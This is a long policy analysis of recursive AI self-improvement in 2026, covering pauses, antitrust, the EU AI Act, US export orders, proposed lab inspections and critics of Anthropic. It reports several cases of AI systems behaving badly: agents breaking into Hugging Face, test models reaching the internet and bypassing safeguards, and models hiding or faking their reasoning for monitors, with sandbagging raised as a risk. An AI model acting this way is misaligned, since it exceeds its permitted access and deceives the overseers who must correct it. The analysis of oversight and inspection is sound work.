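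Felstead had warned about this kind of problem in June. American antitrust law forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. Safety may not be an accepted excuse, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's defence that competing on price would endanger the public. A company that slows down on its own runs little risk because there is no agreement, and on this analysis public statements alone look like a weak basis for the subscribers' case. But a court would take the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold as proof of an agreement.

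Even a weak legal case can take years and cost a lot. In the first version of the table, if pausing together carries an expected legal cost of 0.5, each developer must be 80% confident that the other will pause, up from 67%. If the cost is 1 or more, racing is the better choice however confident they are.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that makes developers stop at specified levels of capability, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Such a law would also supply the enforcement that the second version needs. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much broader measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress hasn't passed it. If it did, the law could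 hold American companies to a pause, but it wouldn't solve the problem of China, where Madden and McDermott want cooperation across borders. The two governments have taken only a small step in that direction. Amodei mentions that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Anthropic slows down by itself

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable.

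The waiting period is aimed at the improvement cycle. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. Häggström calculates that 14-day waits would gain 84 days over six generations of models, on the generous assumption that no progress happens during the waits. In practice, research would continue with the previous model. If the new model makes research twice as fast as the old one does, a 14-day wait delays progress by only seven days, and six waits delay it by 42.

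The delay to training also shows how hard a pause is to verify. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished the initial training of one set of models and planned to spend the six weeks on their later training anyway. From outside, that would look the same as a real delay. METR's staff might be able to tell the difference with enough access to the company's training plans, but a rival deciding whether to slow down too would have to take their word for it.

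## What the law covers and whether inspectors could enter AI companies

Madden and McDermott propose giving outsiders a legal right to inspect AI companies, which would make it easier to check whether a company had slowed down. They propose this partly because they think existing rules don't cover recursive self-improvement. In the version Stuff published, they write that the EU's AI Act doesn't mention it explicitly and is "strictly concerned with risks where humans misuse AI", and that Chinese regulation has taken a similar approach. They also write that the most advanced American models will need authorisation before release "for the next few months at least".

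### What the EU's AI Act covers

Madden and McDermott are right that the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't contain the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but they are wrong that it deals only with misuse. Recital 110, on the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as well as deliberate misuse, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act. (Recitals are the opening paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law. They help courts interpret it but impose no duties.) On the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, the list of risks also includes models "training other models", which is close to the partial self-improvement that Madden and McDermott describe.

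If a company's model poses a systemic risk, roughly one serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, Article 55 requires the company to test the model, reduce the risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it.

Much of the detail is in a Code of Practice that the Commission published in 2025. Signing it is optional, but companies can rely on its safety chapter to comply with the Act, according to the law firm Sidley. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code lists self-improvement as one possible cause. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that the Code also treats the ability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk.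 A company that follows the Code therefore already has to consider roughly the issue that Madden and McDermott think the EU has overlooked.

They could have made a better criticism, which is that the Act may not apply to a model that its developer never releases.

### Models that never leave the company

Pistillo uses "internal deployment" to mean a company making a model available only internally, and calls it an open question whether the Act covers this. The Act applies when a company places a model on the market or puts an AI system into service. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that putting a system into service includes internal use, because the Act's definition includes supplying a system for one's own use. But the definition refers to own use in the EU, and a company whose researchers all work in California could reply that its use takes place elsewhere.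 Pistillo lists a possible answer, which is that the Act also applies when people in the EU use a system's output.

The law also has two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a company markets a model or puts it into service. How long this exemption lasts depends on whether internal use counts as putting a model into service, which is the question Stix and colleagues raise. If it does, the exemption ends when staff start using the model for their work. If it doesn't, the exemption lasts until release, and a company that never releases the model keeps the exemption permanently.

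The other exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Claude wouldn't qualify, because Anthropic sells it. A model that Anthropic kept only for building its successors might qualify, if a court accepted that developing a commercial product counts as scientific research. The exemption would then apply most clearly to the model closest to full recursive self-improvement. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112* shows that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it markets them.

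This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and a Claude model reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first test of the rules. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". This is evidence against the idea that the EU worries only about misuse, since nobody had told the agents to attack these organisations.

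Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

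The Commission has a reasonable case, because the duty in Article 55 to deal with risks from developing a model would mean little if all development were exempt. A company could answer that the duty applies only to models it goes on to sell. Even if the Commission won, restricting a model's sale, which is one of its main penalties, would have no effect on a model that isn't for sale. It would have to rely on fines, which can reach 3% of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with yearly sales of $50 billion.

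### Chinese rules

Madden and McDermott are closer to the truth about China, at least on binding rules. China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mostly concerns what chatbots may say and how companies handle data. It exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so it would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research. Europe has much the same gap, though China's exemption is explicit.

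Chinese officials had nevertheless written about loss of control before the article appeared. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, whose principles include preventing loss of control. The framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

China's official tone on AI sharpened in the autumn. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, the country's economic planning agency said on 3 November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. If "whole life cycle" includes development, the standards could cover models before release. The same month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay isn't a regulation, but because of it, "a similar approach"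 describes China less accurately in December than it did in July.

### What the US government ordered

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could show the government a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

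Ten days later the government imposed something very like a licence by ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials were worried that people could get round Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said other public models could do the same.

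Outsiders couldn't check this because the government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Just Security, a website on law and national security, wrote that the most likely basis was a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented. Export laws normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology, but this order restricted the use of a model.

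On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). The same day, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer.

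The licence requirement lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it no longer needed a licence for either model (quoted in Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely in July.

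The only known legal requirement had already ended when the Galway article appeared, so Madden and McDermott's "will require authorisation" overstates the law. It better describes what was happening in practice. In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration was deciding which organisations got early access, although a White House official denied that it approved releases. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, questioned whether the review was truly voluntary. OpenAI's main rival had just lost its two newest models overnight, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse a request.

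Madden and McDermott also called the American rules chaotic and unclear, and later events supported that description. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials had finished the voluntary framework in time for its August deadline but wouldn't disclose it, and that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

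They suggested that the government might be doing "the right thing for the wrong reasons", because it was acting out of concern for cybersecurity. Under the executive order, officials test how well a model can attack or defend computer systems to decide whether it needs review. A model that was very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking could therefore avoid review, though a model with one ability will often have the other because both depend on programming.

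One part of the June order did affect work inside the company, by barring Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. The Commerce Department could presumably do the same with an unreleased model. That would be a crude way to control self-improvement, since American staff could keep using the model to build the next one.

### Why inspectors would have to go inside

Madden and McDermott worry that a self-improving model could be out of control before its release, and a rule that applies only when a company releases a model can't deal with that. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. If a company held a new model for six months and needed three months to build each successor with AI's help, it could have two newer models by the time it released the first. A government that examined the first model 30 days before release would be studying one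 that the company had already replaced.

California has partly dealt with this through SB 53. According to Pistillo, the law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, but the developers do the assessment themselves. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify which figures companies should report.

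### What an inspector would need to see

Chan and colleagues propose that companies report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. They group the figures by what a government would want to know:

| What the government wants to know | What the inspector would ask for |
|---|---|
| Could an intelligence explosion happen? | How the company divides research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers, and how far shortages of chips or data, long training runs and work that AI can't do hold it up |
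| Has one begun? | AI's share of research contributions, and how fast the company's methods are becoming more efficient |
| Are people still in control? | How managers decide to widen a model's internal use, where AI influences major research decisions, who oversees it, and reports of incidents |

The spending figures could help settle the dispute over whether a shortage of chips would prevent an explosion. Suppose a company doubles the computing power that runs its AI researchers but leaves the amount for experiments unchanged. If progress hardly changes, experiments are probably the bottleneck. If progress speeds up a lot, extra AI researchers help even without extra experiments, and an explosion through software alone becomes more plausible.

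Training efficiency could give an early warning. If training a model to a certain score takes 1,000 chips for a month in January and 250 in July, efficiency has doubled twice in six months. If it doubles twice more by November, so that about 63 chips are enough, the same gain has taken only four months, and the company's methods are improving one and a half times as fast. An outsider who sees only the finished models would find this hard to work out, because better scores can also come from using more chips.

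An inspector could also check a company's own figures, such as Anthropic's figure of 26% for work led by Claude. Grading 200 randomly chosen tasks would estimate that figure to within about six percentage points, which is enough to detect a large error but not a slight exaggeration.

Tests of the model itself would be less reliable, because it might be sandbagging. The inspector would therefore need records of what the model had done in ordinary work. Interviews would help too, because an engineer may know that people have stopped reading the reports they are supposed to approve.

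Madden and McDermott thought their proposal might be controversial, but it has some support in the industry. Chan and co-authors, including Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, want policymakers to consider having outside parties evaluate models before internal use, or stationing auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They cite as examples the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

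### What existed by December 2026

The Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since 2 August. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Its experts could then test the model thoroughly, but they might still not learn how the company uses it.

Illinois passed a law in July that requires yearly independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law of its kind. A yearly audit suits a company whose products change slowly, but at its recent pace Anthropic could release two to six new Claude models between audits.

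Outside auditors could arrive sooner under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

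The closest match to the Galway proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. According to Transformer, an AI policy publication, the draft has one Republican backer and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

| | Who would look | From when | Could the company refuse? |
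|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, through documents and access to models | August 2026 | Only at the risk of a fine, though it could dispute that the Act applies |
| US executive order | Government testers, shortly before release | August 2026 | Officially, yes |
| White House accord | Auditors the company hires | End of 2026 | Yes |
| Illinois law | Independent auditors, once a year | 2028 | No |
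| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Probably 18 months after it becomes law, if it does | No |

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, the evaluators might not start until July 2028, which is a problem for anyone who expects rapid progress. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The evaluators would have no earlier measurements of their own to compare with what they found.

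### Objections to inspection

Companies would worry about their secrets, because an inspector who learned how Anthropic trains its models and then moved on to OpenAI could accidentally pass on a valuable idea. A government could assign each inspector to one company and forbid them to work for a rival for some years after. It could also have them report how fast methods were improving without describing the methods. But Anthropic kept even estimates of algorithmic progress out of METR's published assessment, so companies would probably insist that such figures stay confidential too. A government could still act on them, but the public would have to trust its judgement.

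Inspectors could also make theft easier. At a company with 2,000 technical staff, 20 inspectors would add only 1% to the number of people with access, and they could read records in the company's offices without taking copies. The bigger danger is probably the inspection agency, because a spy there could learn about every leading company. The agency could reduce this risk by leaving the detailed records with the companies and keeping only its findings.

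Another risk is capture, in which inspectors come to serve the people they inspect. Someone who spends years in a company's offices makes friends there, and AI companies pay far more than governments do. Partly for this reason, the American nuclear regulator limits how long its inspectors stay at one plant, and an AI inspectorate could do the same. The risk is greater for the White House accord's auditors, since the companies choose them and can presumably replace them.

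A government could also misuse inspections. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let it slow down every company except one it favours. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to supply a model without its guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An administration in a dispute like that could send inspectors to disrupt the company's work. In its June statement Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Inspections would need similar protections, such as published criteria that apply to every company and a right of appeal to a court.

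Even honest and competent inspectors would need to know what counts as a violation. Nuclear inspectors can compare a reactor's temperature with a limit that engineers agreed long ago, but an AI inspector who found that AI was leading half of a company's research would have no legal limit to compare that with. Madden and McDermott ask for a right to inspect but don't say what should happen after a worrying inspection. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare responses in advance, for example by making further development conditional on better monitoring or by limiting how fast capabilities may increase.

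Madden and McDermott write from Ireland, while Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco. EU officials can demand documents and fine a company that wants European customers, but they can't enter its Californian offices without the US government's consent. If it refused, a European right of inspection would cover only the companies' European offices, though the US government could send its own inspectors and share what they found.

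## Anthropic's two roles, building powerful AI and warning about it

Until inspectors can enter AI companies, outsiders depend heavily on what the companies choose to publish. Madden and McDermott do too, since their main evidence that self-improvement has begun is Anthropic's own figure for how much of its code Claude writes. In the version Stuff published, they open by noting that Anthropic is known for building powerful AI while warning about its dangers. They don't say whether they find this responsible, hypocritical or merely good for business, though other people have argued for each view. They also don't mention that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

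### The case for building at the frontier

Amodei explains the company's reasoning most fully in his November essay. He argues that the danger from AI depends on how developers train, test and protect their models, so it isn't a fixed probability. Many organisations can build powerful AI. If a careful company stays out, he thinks, people lose some of the benefits or authoritarian states get the technology. A careful company that takes part can show that caution and commercial success are compatible, and its rivals may copy it. He calls this a "race to the top", and says it doesn't mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

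Recruitment is one way this is supposed to work. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks the method works best for the leading company, but concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

The June essay also argues that the world needs direct evidence from inside AI companies, because public tests can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. This is true, but Anthropic doesn't have to be one of those companies. METR gathered its evidence by spending eleven weeks there, and inspectors could do the same at any developer. A better argument may be that somebody has to publish first. Anthropic published figures on Claude's share of its work in June and more detailed ones in September,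 and OpenAI released success rates for its own agents in November. If Anthropic's figures encouraged OpenAI to publish, that would be a small example of a race to the top, although OpenAI may have planned to publish anyway.

Amodei's main claim is that AI is less dangerous than it would be without Anthropic. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 20% without the company, and its example lowers this to 15% by making the whole industry more careful. Suppose also that competition from Anthropic brings the most dangerous models forward by two years, and that each lost year of preparation raises the risk by a sixth. The risk then rises from 15% to 17.5% after one lost year and 20.4% after two, which cancels the benefit. Nobody knows the real numbers. Amodei says the company's record validates the strategy, but nobody can tell from that record what would have happened without the company.

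Competition can also make a careful company less careful. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. If every company promised only to match the others, none would have to improve, so a race to the top needs at least one company that does more than its rivals.

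### Critics who object to the building

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 90 people published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company".

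The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The Future of Life Institute publicised it, and two of the institute's founders, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, signed it. Other signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed AI debate. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, as did Noah Giansiracusa, the mathematician who saw Anthropic's June figures as evidence of a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". The signatories evidently don't all believe the warning, but they agree that a company that does believe it shouldn't behave like this.

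They ask readers to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but don't say what rejecting it would involve. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes a different last line, about curbing the company's political influence, which may come from an earlier draft. Aguirre makes a much clearer demand, that Anthropic immediately stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Verdon presumably wouldn't support that, so it can't be the whole group's demand.

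Tegmark accuses Anthropic of having "two faces", because its executives warn the public about self-improvement but boast about it to investors in private. The institute cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation in which the company promised an "algorithm for AI self-teaching". By October 2026, however, Anthropic was making the same pitch openly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's stock market listing documents that recursive self-improvement is its core business plan. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

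Other critics focus on how little Anthropic is slowing down. Häggström compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In September he compared Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50 km/h, but he changed that figure to 85 after Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using new models for research. He thinks the driver has to stop the car. Karpf is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race whose speed he wants to help set.

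A company can consistently warn about a technology while building it if its involvement makes the technology safer. To answer Amodei, the critics need to show that Anthropic makes things worse overall, but the statement contains no argument for this. Häggström's metaphor has a similar gap because it includes only one car, while the dispute is largely about what other AI developers would do.

The critics have a stronger argument when they ask what would make Anthropic stop. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't say what would convince him. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade. Evidently the company doesn't consider such an estimate reason enough to stop. The promise it dropped in February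 was the closest thing it had to a public test for when to stop.

### Critics who suspect marketing

Anthropic's warnings and its preparations for the stock market overlapped throughout 2026:

| Date | Warning or slowdown | Stock market listing |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | | Anthropic files confidential paperwork |
| 4 June | It publishes *When AI builds itself* | |
| Mid-September | Amodei asks the industry to slow down | |
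| 26 October | | Reporters describe the full public filing |
| 19 November | | Trading begins |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the training delay | |

Nolan reported in June that some observers, whom she didn't name, wondered whether the essay was partly meant to create excitement before the listing. This is plausible, because a company that warns that its product may soon build its own successor is also saying that the product is extremely good. A tobacco company gets no such benefit from admitting that cigarettes cause cancer. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press, and raised about $81 billion in the largest listing on record. If the warnings made investors willing to pay even 1% more, Anthropic raised about $800 million more because of them.

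But the warnings are older than the listing. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic publicly warned as early as 2023 that using advanced AI in AI research could accelerate catastrophic risks. The institute cites this warning as evidence of hypocrisy, but its early date also suggests that Anthropic didn't invent it to sell shares. Anthropic may still have timed the essay for effect, but it publishes so much that it will usually have published something shortly before any important date.

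### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Critics use the term here to mean that a company shapes the rules so that they hurt its competitors more than itself. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quoted Sacks as saying Anthropic had an agenda to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through states like California. Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws and supported California's SB 53, which makes large AI companies publish their safety rules.

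SB 53 is poor evidence for the charge. It applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it covers Anthropic but exempts nearly every start-up that might compete with it. The legal speed limit that Amodei now proposes could hurt Anthropic more than its rivals. If developers had to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the rule would mostly delay the leaders, and a company three months behind could almost catch up.

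The Center for AI Safety makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills. The Future of Life Institute says the company wouldn't support an earlier Californian bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and that Anthropic's draft federal bill, leaked in October, would weaken state laws. Both complaints could be fair if Anthropic wants regulation but prefers it mild. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by 30 November Amodei was writing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If the institute describes the October draft correctly, either Anthropic had changed its position or the draft didn't match its public statements.

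### Motive and evidence

Whether Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code doesn't depend on what the company hoped to gain by publishing the number. Salvaggio mentions the coming share sale, but his main objection is that tests a computer can mark show little about the rest of research. This objection would be just as strong if Anthropic had no financial interest in the claim.

A company's motives matter more when outsiders can't check its claims, because they have to rely on what it chooses to publish. Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much AI is speeding up its research. A high estimate may impress investors, but it also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy and makes regulation more likely. METR thought the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration. A company that exaggerated at every opportunity wouldn't have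 done that, so readers should consider a document's audience before deciding which way it is likely to be biased.

People who trust Anthropic can misread its evidence too. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) said the company was right to issue the warning and had understated the danger. But he thought a 52-fold speedup applied to Claude's own code, when it applied to a small training program that Claude had rewritten. He also expected self-improvement to shrink the time between innovations from months to "literally seconds", which is hard to reconcile with training runs that take months. He made a better point about China, which the June essay never mentions even though a pause would probably need its cooperation.

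### Conduct that would tell the views apart

What Anthropic does is evidence of sincerity only if a sincere company would be more likely to do it than one that wanted publicity. Suppose you start out thinking the two are equally likely. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of publicity-seekers would warn investors about catastrophic risks, seeing such a warning raises the chance of sincerity only from 50% to 51%. If 40% of sincere companies and 10% of publicity-seekers would delay an important model, seeing a delay raises it to 80%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a costly action should count for more than another essay. (Even perfect proof of sincerity wouldn't answer Häggström, whose objection is that Anthropic isn't stopping.)

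Disclosures that harm the company are one kind of costly action. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's filing warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the filing's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors can sue a company that omits a known risk, so lawyers include every risk they can think of.

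Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making AI do what people intend as fairly ordinary. This counts against the marketing theory, since a warning designed for investors would probably be strongest in the document written for them. It fits better with a company that believes the warning and worries that investors won't like it.

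A company's admissions of failure are more convincing than its claims that its products are dangerously powerful. Anthropic reported that a promising method its agents had found didn't produce a significant improvement when researchers tried it on a full-sized model. Amodei also wrote in September that Anthropic had experienced incidents similar to the attack on Hugging Face, though less severe. Neither admission makes Claude look more impressive to customers, except perhaps those who want a model that can hack.

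Slowing down is a better test, provided that Anthropic loses something by it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that besides the six-week delay to training, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and that some launches have slipped as a result. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from making models more capable to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior people. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it.

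It is hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Investors didn't seem to mind, since its shares rose on the day of the announcement. Anthropic may also have given up less by delaying, because a rival had slowed down too. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet. The 14-day wait, the measure aimed most directly at self-improvement, is probably the smallest sacrifice. Still, Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down alone, and a month later it did more than he had expected.

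Anthropic has also accepted outside checks. In September it promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and it has since begun working with them. METR has publicly criticised the company's risk reports, and a company interested only in publicity would be less likely to expose itself to such criticism. But Anthropic can choose whom it invites and what they publish, as it did when it removed much of METR's evidence. An inspection it could not legally refuse would test its reports much better, though agreeing to one would reveal little about its motives.

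### What employees told Axios

Five days after the shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

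Two dozen people are a small fraction of the staff, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The report also doesn't separate the two companies, so it can't show how common these fears are at Anthropic. Although the claim that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones might please investors, an employee with shares has little to gain from telling a reporter that the company's best products may never go on sale. So the report is decent evidence that people inside these companies believe the warnings. It also supports the critics who object to building such models, since the companies kept training models that many of their own staff considered too dangerous to release.

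An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and mentioned the delay to training. In the reply as Axios quotes it, the spokesperson doesn't dispute that employees have these fears. The reply also supports Madden and McDermott's argument for inspections, that a model could be out of human control before release.

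Some of the people Axios spoke to wanted the strongest models to stay inside the leading companies. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models, but the companies could still use them to build more powerful ones, and fewer outsiders could see what they can do. Anthropic has partly taken this approach by pausing general releases until its safeguards improve, but its researchers can use a new model to improve the next one after two weeks.

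### Using Anthropic's figures against its conclusion

Madden and McDermott use the 80% figure from Anthropic's essay to dispute the company's statement that "we are not there yet", though much of the disagreement comes from using "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. Their argument also makes Anthropic's essay harder to dismiss as hype. Two academics with no AI model to sell concluded from the same figures that a slow form of recursive self-improvement had already arrived, which is more than Anthropic claimed when it was about to sell shares.

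Madden and McDermott did take Anthropic's figures on trust, however. They leave out the share sale and Favaro and Clark's warning that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. If Anthropic had exaggerated Claude's share of the work, the article's only remaining evidence that self-improvement had begun would have been a conference in Galway and a count of research papers. METR has since examined internal data and concluded that AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's research, so Madden and McDermott's trust in the general picture seems justified, but they couldn't have known that in July.
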